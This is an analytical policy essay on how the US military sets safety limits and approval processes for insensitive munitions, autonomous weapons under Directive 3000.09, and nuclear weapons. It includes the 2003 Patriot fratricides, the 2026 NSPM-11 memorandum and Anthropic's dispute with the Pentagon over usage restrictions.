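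His office also staged a demonstration. Testers put a conventional weapon under one wing of an A-4 attack aircraft and a less sensitive one under the other, then hit each with a 23 mm high-explosive incendiary round. The less sensitive weapon burned and damaged the aircraft, but a pilot would have had time to eject. The conventional one detonated and destroyed the aircraft. According to Beauregard, neither the Air Force nor the Navy offices for air-launched weapons took any interest. Their objection was about how often such a detonation would happen, which one shot at each weapon could not show.

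People also resisted the policy in practice. *Strike weapons and IM master plans published* recounts that the Navy left the requirement out of its plan for strike weapons, most of which it stores and handles on carriers. More than one contractor told Beauregard they had been told to ignore the policy.

The Navy relaxed its policy in the first revision, in May 1986, which *Revision of the Navy Insensitive Munition policy* reproduces. It recognized that "lack of technology, prohibitive costs, or urgent operational requirements" could prevent compliance, and created a formal waiver. Each request had to include a technical assessment and pass through two committees before a board made the decision. Reviewers had to check every year that the reasons for the waiver still held.

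A June 1989 revision dropped the 1995 deadline. According to *Navy goal of complete transition to Insensitive Munitions by 1995 revised*, new designs still had to meet the requirements, but the Navy would modify existing weapons only where this was "technically, operationally, and fiscally feasible". It would start with 15 priority munitions, including general-purpose bombs and several missiles and torpedoes.

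All 15 were what Navy assessors called "ship killers", munitions that could damage a ship badly enough to send it home for repairs. Flares and 20 mm ammunition were not in this category. This distinction was a rough form of graded assurance.

Missiles were the hardest munitions to make insensitive. *Third revision of the Navy Insensitive Munitions Policy* explains that a large rocket motor holds far more propellant than the missile's warhead holds explosive, and that work on less sensitive motors began about 15 years after work on less sensitive explosives. In 1994 the Navy made rocket propulsion the first priority of its development program.

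### The law of 2001 and the move to plans

The other services had joined the policy in 1987, and in 1999 a Pentagon memorandum exempted munitions produced by 26 January of that year. Munitions under contracts signed by that date were to be improved at every feasible opportunity, and anything under a later contract had to comply or have a waiver. Melita reported in 2003, in *U.S. DoD Insensitive Munitions and Energetic Materials Program Perspective*, that almost everything by then fell under the last rule.

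Congress put the requirement into law in December 2001, as section 2389 of Title 10. The one-sentence provision, *Ensuring safety regarding insensitive munitions* (2001), requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure, "to the extent practicable", that insensitive munitions the department is developing or buying are safe when subject to "unplanned stimuli", the official term for events such as fires and impacts. It contains no deadline, test or penalty. Read literally, it applies only to munitions that are already insensitive and does not require others to be made so. Hayles and Melita both quote it without the word "insensitive", which makes it cover all munitions, and Pentagon policy has followed the broader reading. A 2003 directive required every system containing explosives or propellants to meet the insensitive munitions criteria.

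Like American law, STANAG 4439 is vague about how insensitive munitions must be. Countries that ratify it agree to introduce munitions that are "as insensitive as reasonably practicable", according to the Government of Canada's *DAOD 3002-2, Insensitive Munitions*.

Someone still has to decide what is practicable, and by 2003 waiver requests went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a committee of senior officers that reviews what the services ask to buy. Each request covered one munition and had to include a plan for making later purchases comply. So few weapons complied that a backlog of requests built up. Beyard adds that a single request did not show the council the requesting office's other work or priorities.

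In July 2004 the Pentagon therefore ordered strategic plans. Each program executive office, which manages a group of related weapons, lists all its munitions with their current and predicted test results, the money available for improvements, and the unfunded work. Plans were annual at first and later covered two years. The *U.S. Navy Insensitive Munitions Handbook*, by Tomasello, Hayden and colleagues, describes the Navy's process under rules of March 2017. When the council approves a plan, it also authorizes purchases of the non-compliant munitions in it for those two years. A munition that is not in a plan needs a separate "out-of-cycle" waiver.

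Plans let the council compare weapons and direct money to the worst of them, which single waivers did not. They also made exceptions easier to get, since one approval can cover an entire portfolio. Hayles, who supported the change, expected it to ease the burden of a noncompliant inventory. He also thought the spending levels in the approved plans would in effect define "to the extent practicable", so a service's budget would determine its legal duty.

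### What conversion has cost and achieved

Public figures on compliance are scarce. Hayles, Beyard and the Navy handbook give no percentage of munitions that comply, and the services report test results in plans that go to the council. Hayles thought in 2005 that full compliance within twenty years was unrealistic. According to the Army's 2011 presentation, which covers 15 types of artillery and mortar round, the TNT versions failed every test. The versions filled with Composition B, a stronger explosive, also failed every test, except that the 60 mm mortar rounds passed the bullet test.

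None of these sources gives a total cost of conversion either, but some costs are known. The Pentagon budgeted $218.2 million for joint research between 2006 and 2013. The standoff missile's designers included the requirement from the start, and Hayles puts its share of development cost at under five percent, excluding earlier laboratory work on the explosive. He writes that changing an existing weapon costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to tens of millions and often brings only a partial improvement.

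Lost performance is harder to estimate because it depends on the weapon. The missile's explosive is less sensitive than the one the Air Force had traditionally used in large warheads, and it also produces more blast. Hayles warns that designers cannot improve every kind of performance at once while making an explosive safer, and that a weapon designed to throw fragments needs a different mixture from one designed for blast. He considers duds a matter of design and testing, and does not compare dud rates.

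The Army's best evidence from the field is two incidents. In September 2009 a roadside bomb in Afghanistan hit an armoured vehicle carrying sixteen less sensitive mortar rounds. Their fuzes separated from the shells and none of the rounds fully detonated. Two years earlier, 3.3 tons of propellant had burned in a factory fire in Arkansas without injuring anyone or destroying the building. The responsible office chose these successes, and its presentation mentions no failures.

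### One artillery shell

The M795, the Army's 155 mm high-explosive shell, holds about 24 pounds of explosive in a steel body. When filled with TNT, it failed all six tests, so the Army could buy more only with a waiver.

By 2005 separate projects had found less sensitive fillings for several shells and mortar rounds, but each used a different mixture. Rutkowski, Cirincione and Patel (2010), in *Common Low-cost Insensitive Munitions Explosive to Replace TNT and Comp B*, report that these mixtures cost more than $10 a pound and would have added at least $200 to the price of an M795. Factories able to load them all would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars more.

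The program office looked for one cheap filling that would suit many rounds. It gathered 23 candidates and tested nine as replacements for TNT. A candidate had to do at least as well as TNT in every early test and better in at least one. Five did, and three of those then passed the sympathetic reaction test without barriers between the shells, which no artillery shell had done before. The team could not choose between the three after the first round of tests, so it tested them further and selected IMX-101 in 2008.

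IMX-101 added much less cost than the earlier fillings did. BAE Systems, which makes it, repeats *Time* magazine's 2010 figures of $8 a pound for IMX-101 and $6 for TNT. At those prices, the new filling adds about $48 to a shell, before the cost of the vented plug, the new booster and the test program. Rutkowski and colleagues compared fragments from shells detonated in a pool of water and found no significant difference between IMX-101 and TNT.

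The redesigned shell passed five of the six tests. In the bullet test, a second bullet caused a fireball, and the shell broke into three large pieces and threw its nose plug 31 metres. That result met the criteria in force when the program started, but the Army had since changed the test from one bullet to three and redefined the reaction types, so the shell scored a Type IV and failed. The Army still listed it among its "Fully-IM" munitions in the same presentation, and BAE Systems claims that IMX-101 passed all of the Army's safety criteria.

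Strictly, the shell still needed an exception. Under the planning system, the Army could list its five passes and one failure and ask the council for permission to buy it while deciding whether passing the last test was worth another redesign. The TNT version would have needed the same permission, though it failed every test. Both shells are non-compliant under the rules, and only the comparison in the plan favours the better one.

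A shell can also lose compliance when its fuze changes. Samuels, who worked on the IMX-101 shell for the Army, explained that a new guided fuze reaches deep into the nose, so crews have to remove the booster charge to fit it. The shell would not comply once that fuze was fitted. An Army official also told MilitarySpot that units would keep firing the older TNT-filled rounds until none were left.

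### A limit on severity without a probability

The fuze standard limits how often something may go wrong, whereas the insensitive munitions requirement assumes that something has gone wrong and limits how violently the munition may respond. The tests and pass criteria do not depend on how likely a fire or bullet strike is. A threat hazard assessment identifies which dangers a munition could meet, but a danger expected once in a thousand years leads to the same test as one expected every month.

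This makes the evidence much easier to get, because testers can set fire to a real shell and see what happens instead of having to demonstrate a rate of one in a million. The test plan for the M795 called for 34 shells in total, only two of them for slow heating. Two shells reveal very little about how often failures occur. If both burn mildly, the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, with *n* = 2, still allows a failure rate of up to 78 percent at 95 percent confidence. Engineers trust so few trials because they expect identical shells to react to identical heating in much the same way. This judgment about physics is less reliable when the real fire differs from the test.

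The missing probability also explains why the cost dispute never ended. Suppose the Army buys 100,000 shells at $48 extra each, or $4.8 million, and the better shells would prevent a loss the size of Camp Doha, which Hayles puts at $40 million. Counting only property, the purchase breaks even if the chance of such a loss over the life of the shells would otherwise be 12 percent. At $200 extra per shell, the chance would have to be 50 percent. Counting lives would lower both figures considerably. The program offices in 1985 thought the chance was too small to justify the cost, while Beauregard pointed to accidents that had already happened. The regime doesn't require anyone to estimate that chance.

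Leaving the probability out also has an advantage. A fire at sea or an attack on a depot is hard to predict, and a program manager who wanted to save money could always argue that one was unlikely. That argument doesn't apply to a test that starts with a fire, though the manager can still make it when asking for an exception.

### The five questions

1. **Which event must not happen?** The munition must not react violently when a fire, bullet, fragment, shaped charge jet or neighbouring detonation reaches it. The requirement does not cover the chance of the accident or attack itself.

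2. **What limit applies?** The munition may do no worse than burn in the heating, bullet and fragment tests, and no worse than explode without detonating in the other two. No probability applies.

3. **What evidence counts, and who has to produce it?** The program tests a small number of complete munitions, after reviewers approve its assessment of the threats.

4. **Who approves?** A board in each service scores the reactions. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council decides whether a service may buy a munition that fails.

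5. **How are exceptions made?** The service lists the munition in a strategic plan, and approval of the plan allows purchases for two years. Munitions outside any plan need their own waiver, and those that factories had produced by 26 January 1999 are exempt.

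## Autonomous weapons: review by senior officials instead of a number

A munition can pass every test for fuzes and insensitive munitions and still kill the wrong people. For example, a missile's fuze can arm at a safe distance and its warhead can detonate on time, but its software may have selected an allied aircraft. The Pentagon calls this an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. For weapons that select their own targets, the Pentagon relies on senior officials to judge whether the risk is acceptable and gives them no failure rate to judge it against.

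### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. Its software classifies radar tracks as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The crew can approve each engagement or let the system fire by itself.

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew sent an electronic request for identification, got no answer and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The next day an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to him, fired at what turned out to be a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the software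 classified it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. The software's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were based on such weapons worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq, so they were broad enough to include a descending aircraft. The battery was waiting for its communications equipment and had no access to the wider air picture. Crews had learned to react quickly to generic threats but had little practice in spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed as well. In the F/A-18 case, Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the order was only to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were.

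In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It credited the system with engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and identified three weaknesses. Electronic identification worked poorly, as exercises had already shown. Crews knew too little about what else was in the air. Operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

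The error rate in these cases depends heavily on the denominator. Patriot engaged 11 targets, nine missiles and two aircraft, and both aircraft (18 percent of the targets) were friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. The task force estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which puts the rate at one in a million or lower. That rate would satisfy the fuze standard, but Patriot still killed three airmen in eleven days because its batteries were watching so many aircraft.

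### What counts as autonomous

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that it does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

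The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, whereas a semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and prioritize targets by itself, and a missile that guides itself to a target after launch can qualify as semi-autonomous. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets someone watch an engagement and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

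A specific target group means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. A whole class of targets, or even one model of tank, is too general. A drone is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it to attack the six tanks on her screen and its software works out which to hit first. The same drone, with the same sensors and software, is autonomous if she sends it to patrol a valley and destroy any tank of that model.

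The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". A US government paper of August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, calls the term flexible and says the right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon.

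According to the Congressional Research Service, the requirement refers to broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so nobody has to approve each shot. A commander who sends an autonomous drone into an area where she knows only enemy vehicles are operating may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the strike.

Some of the supporting requirements are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Engineers can test both requirements, but whether the overall level of human judgment is appropriate is a matter of policy.

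### Testing without a pass mark

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification and validation, which check that engineers built the system correctly and that it suits its purpose. It must then undergo realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The Pentagon also wants an analysis of unanticipated behaviour that emerges from the system. If developers change the software after the first operational tests, they must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features.

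The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires the military to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, and defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Failures include human error, software faults, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so the Patriot shootdowns would count.

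The directive lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the research priorities that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees. The same official must oversee concrete, testable requirements for all parts of these weapons that do not use AI. For the parts that do, the corresponding task is to develop testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, one of which is that AI should be reliable within defined uses. The directive also applies MIL-STD-882, whose levels of rigor for software do not produce a failure rate either.

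A single number would be hard to write because the rate of wrongful attacks depends on what is near the weapon. Suppose a drone recognizes 95 percent of enemy tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank:

| Where the drone searches | Tanks it attacks | Civilian vehicles it attacks | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line: 50 tanks, 50 civilian vehicles | 47.5 | 0.05 | About 0.1% |
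| Near a town: 5 tanks, 5,000 civilian vehicles | 4.75 | 5 | About 51% |

The software is equally accurate in both places, so a limit on its error rate per vehicle would not distinguish between the two missions. A limit on the share of attacks that are wrongful would have to include a description of the place. Fuze designers have less of this problem because a shell's acceleration and spin do not depend on who lives near the target.

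Even a modest limit takes many tests to demonstrate. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have to show the drone about 3,000 civilian vehicles without an error to be 95 percent confident that it misidentifies at most one in 1,000. The result would apply only to vehicles, weather and terrain like those in the tests. An enemy can also learn what the software looks for and disguise tanks as trucks or trucks as tanks. Simulation can supply more trials, but only of situations its designers thought to include.

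A numerical limit is still possible. The Pentagon could set one per encounter for a named type of target and environment, and approve the weapon only for those. The directive already ties approval to such conditions but leaves officials to decide what rate is acceptable in them.

### Two reviews before a weapon reaches the field

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapon is exempt. For large programs, formal development starts at Milestone B, the official decision to begin full engineering work. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, so a prototype used in an exercise does not need the second approval.

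| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
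| Failures | The design minimizes their chance and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed reliability under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

Before development, the officials also check the limits on time and area and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. In both reviews, they check any weapon that uses AI against the department's ethical principles for AI and its plan for applying them.

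The review applies graded assurance without a numerical threshold. The planned tests must reach "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. This would justify requiring more evidence for a large armed aircraft than for a small drone with a grenade, but the directive does not specify how much more. At the second review, the officials verify that tests have assessed the weapon's performance and decide for themselves whether the results are good enough.

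A working group supports the approvers and advises programs on whether a weapon needs review. It includes the department's lawyers, test office and chief AI officer, as well as the Joint Staff, and every member must work for the federal government. The approvers are far more senior than the engineers on a fuze board and have broader responsibilities, including the department's strategy and weapons purchases. They are outside the program but belong to the department that wants the weapon.

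A new version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Adding autonomy to an existing weapon can also trigger a review. The directive does not say how much retraining of an AI system amounts to a substantial change, although programs can ask the working group for advice. A small update may need new tests but no new approval, and many small updates could add up to a weapon very different from the one the officials approved.

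### What is exempt, and who can waive the review

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior approvals:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only materiel targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, also against materiel targets only.
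- Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to materiel targets.

These weapons still have to meet the directive's testing requirements and pass a legal review. A commander who wants to use one outside its exempt purpose needs the senior approvals.

A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles appears to fit the second category. The exemption is practical because a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve each shot, and operators under attack most need the weapon. But the Pentagon's dictionary counts aircraft as materiel, so limiting such weapons to materiel targets does not protect the crew of a friendly aircraft. The system involved in the two shootdowns would now probably go through ordinary acquisition procedures without the senior review.

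In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if any one of the four participating officials requests it. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver removes the approvals and the checks that go with them, but the separate testing requirements stay in force. The Navy's 1986 insensitive munitions policy was stricter in one respect, because reviewers had to check each year that the reasons for a waiver still held.

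Congress requires the secretary of defense to keep it informed about autonomous weapons, though this doesn't give it a vote on any weapon. The Congressional Research Service lists three laws, under which the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, report to them every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and tell Congress about any waiver.

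### What the public knows about the reviews

The Pentagon has published very little about how it applies the policy. Its officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has disclosed little about the reviews or the weapons that have gone through them. The public therefore cannot tell how many weapons the officials have approved, rejected or sent back for more tests, or how long the reviews took.

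A broader audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, gives some indirect evidence. It examined how the department applies Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that the department knew of 378 uses of AI in February. A 2021 memorandum set six tenets for Responsible AI, including governance and testing, and a 2022 plan divided them into 64 lines of effort.

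GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between 12 June and 14 August 2025 and asked each about one AI project, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports. The projects included automatic target recognition and surveillance, so they were not all weapons. The counts were:

| Answer | Projects out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
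| Had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in guidance | 9 |
| Would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment | 7 |
| Did not know whether they would | 3 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had no requirements that matched the tenets | 4 |

GAO cautioned that ten projects cannot show how common these problems are across the department. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the audit's director, Alissa Czyz, explained that the answers were the officials' own accounts and that some projects were at an early stage. The four projects that had found no risks may have looked less carefully, so the six that had found some are not necessarily the worst. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are more worrying, because an autonomous weapon cannot pass its second review without a monitoring regime.

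The audit also found that only three of the ten posts in the central office's Responsible AI division were filled in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but had not carried them out when GAO published the audit.

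These gaps matter for Directive 3000.09 because both senior reviews check whether AI weapons are consistent with the plan with the 64 lines of effort, and some of the tools and guidance that would help a program show this may not exist yet. Since August 2025 the chief AI officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who both promotes new technology and votes at the first review.

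### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", gives the secretary of defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. It calls him the Secretary of War because the department has used Department of War as a secondary name since September 2025.

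The deadline fell on 3 September, but the 2023 directive is still the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without publishing it. The law on notifying the defence committees does not require the department to tell the public.

The new directive has to fit the memorandum's policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI. The policy also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit to the White House standard methods for testing AI used in national security, which could make the senior reviews more consistent. None of these passages sets a failure rate or abolishes the reviews, but officials looking for barriers to remove would probably consider them.

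Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and harm civilians, and that allies might respond by restricting American bases or overflight. An adversary could then try to provoke an incident by tricking a hastily fielded weapon. He asked how the new directive would prevent this, whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing such weapons had staff working on civilian harm.

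His argument includes harm that a count of deaths leaves out. The 2003 shootdowns killed three people, but a single incident in a host country could also cause the United States to lose a base. His argument also implies that a weapon's error rate in tests may understate the danger, because an enemy who wants a particular mistake will look for the conditions that produce it.

### Anthropic and the limits a supplier can set

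The Pentagon also had a dispute in 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, over who may restrict the use of AI in weapons. Anthropic supplied models to the department and wanted to keep its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, which cut it off from defence work, and Anthropic went to court.

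The department had already redefined Responsible AI in its new AI strategy in January to mean using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, GAO reports. NSPM-11 went further in June by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system on which the military depends. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. Agencies can grant exceptions for at most a year and must report them to the White House within 30 days. The 2023 directive sets no such time limit on the waiver for autonomous weapons.

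By 1 October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The dispute is about whether frontier models are reliable enough to select targets, and who decides when the evidence is sufficient. The first question is technical, and evidence could help settle it. A democratic government has good reasons not to let a supplier veto lawful military operations, and a company can't see classified tests that might prove it wrong. But the company knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do, and a ban in a contract does not depend on how carefully officials conduct a review. Without the supplier's restriction, the only safeguards are the directive and the laws of war.

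### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department planned to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and wanted the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress did not pass the legislation they wanted, the secretary could delegate his existing powers.

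Congress was considering a similar body. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorize a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The House had no equivalent provision at the time.

Who controls testing matters because the senior reviewers rely on the results. The Pentagon's operational test office, which is separate from the buyers, now approves the test plans for major programs. If that authority moved to a command whose mission is to field autonomous weapons quickly, the command would have an interest in results that let it do so. It would also have more experience of how the weapons behave, which could improve the tests. Much would depend on whether the test office could still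 reject a plan.

### Too slow or too thin

Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, where a system doesn't do exactly what its makers intend. In January he also complained that the department runs on committee cycles of months and years. Two rounds of approval by three senior officials could take longer than the useful life of a cheap drone that its makers update every few weeks. There is also pressure to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, the subject of a memorandum described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

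Delay can lead to deaths as well as higher costs. Soldiers without a working defence against drones are in danger. A US government paper of March 2018 also argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and reduce civilian casualties. If a particular weapon does this, delaying it also harms civilians. The argument still needs evidence that the weapon is accurate where it will be used, which the reviews are supposed to examine.

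Critics can reply that the current rules are already permissive. Many defensive weapons are exempt, semi-autonomous weapons need no senior approval, and one official can waive the review. The approvers apply words such as "appropriate", "sufficient" and "acceptable" in private, and two careful groups could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, partly because of concerns about accountability and the risk of malfunction.

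Software makes the second complaint more serious. All copies of a targeting program share its faults, so an enemy's new paint pattern or an unusual civilian truck that confuses one drone may confuse thousands on the same day. If the weapon is approved only once, reviewers have to find such faults in advance, or the people monitoring it afterwards have to find them before many copies have attacked.

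Nobody outside the department can tell how far either complaint is right. A record of how many weapons went through review, how long each review took and what changed as a result would show whether officials are delaying good weapons or approving weak ones. The department could publish much of this without revealing how any weapon works. Until it does, critics who say review causes serious delays are relying on the general slowness of Pentagon committees, and those who say it is not rigorous enough are relying on the wording of the directive.

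### The five questions

1. **Which event must not happen?** The weapon must not use force against people or objects that its commanders or operators did not intend to attack, or cause unacceptable collateral damage.

2. **What limit applies?** No numerical limit applies. Officials must find that the design minimizes failures to an acceptable level and allows appropriate human judgment.

3. **What evidence counts, and who has to produce it?** The military service or agency that owns the weapon must supply realistic tests, including against countermeasures, a legal review, and evidence that operators understand the system. After fielding it must monitor for changes that call for new tests.

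4. **Who approves?** Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve the weapon before development and again before fielding, with a different under secretary in one of the seats the second time.

5. **How are exceptions made?** Four categories of weapon are exempt from senior review. For the rest, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, and the department must tell Congress.

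## Nuclear weapons: one in a billion, and how it is claimed

Nuclear weapons, unlike autonomous weapons, have strict numerical safety limits, but the evidence that they meet those limits is indirect. The United States has not detonated a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, and nobody can crash or burn thousands of warheads to count how many detonate. Engineers instead argue from the weapon's design, using physics and judgment.

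The goal is surety, the US term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, though the Department of Defense concedes that the nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of the term. Insiders refer to the "always/never" rule: a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise.

### Bombs on crashed aircraft

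In a typical modern warhead, detonators set off a shell of conventional high explosive around a plutonium core, called the pit. If the detonators fire together, the explosive squeezes the pit evenly and starts a nuclear reaction. If the explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, it squeezes the pit unevenly and should release little or no nuclear energy, but the blast still scatters plutonium.

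Early bombs kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule, which the crew usually inserted in flight. Capsules exposed workers to more radiation and could not work in ballistic missiles, because nobody could insert one in flight (Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). In the late 1950s designers sealed the pit inside the weapon. From then on, only switches and similar devices kept electrical energy from the detonators.

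These devices were easier to defeat than their designers thought. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that a 28-volt signal from the aircraft operated many of the switches, so a loose or shorted wire in a crash could operate them too. Other devices sensed acceleration or air pressure, which are much the same whether a crew drops a bomb on purpose or by accident.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. One broke apart on the ground, and the other came down by parachute. Weaver cites a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons. Jones wrote that this single accident had damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on the bomb that came down by parachute. A low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", stopped the firing signal.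 Shorted wires and human error had turned on switches of this kind on other flights.

In December 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of the weapons burned. Wolfgang notes that the designers had not anticipated extreme cold combined with intense heat.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. Seven of the eleven crew members died, and the conventional explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs detonated when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. The United States took home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation, and did not recover one bomb from the sea until April. In January 1968 another B-52 with four bombs crashed onto the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the ice with plutonium. The Air Force had been keeping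 armed bombers in the air around the clock, but stopped the day after the crash.

None of the 32 accidents in the official count caused a nuclear explosion. By the 3/*n* rule, 32 trials without a failure imply only that the failure rate is below about 9 percent. The record supports an even weaker bound, because some of the early weapons had no nuclear capsule inside.

### The Walske letter

The military had already tried to decide how much risk was tolerable. Weaver describes an early study that assumed the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It proposed a maximum chance of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. A second study estimated a one in five chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in any decade if the weapons were on aircraft.

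By 1967 a typical requirement allowed a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation but gave no denominator. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), this changed after Carl Walske saw a problem with applying the limit to each weapon. Walske chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, which then built the weapons. He saw that a stockpile of about 10,000 would have roughly a one-in-100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, which no official could have defended.

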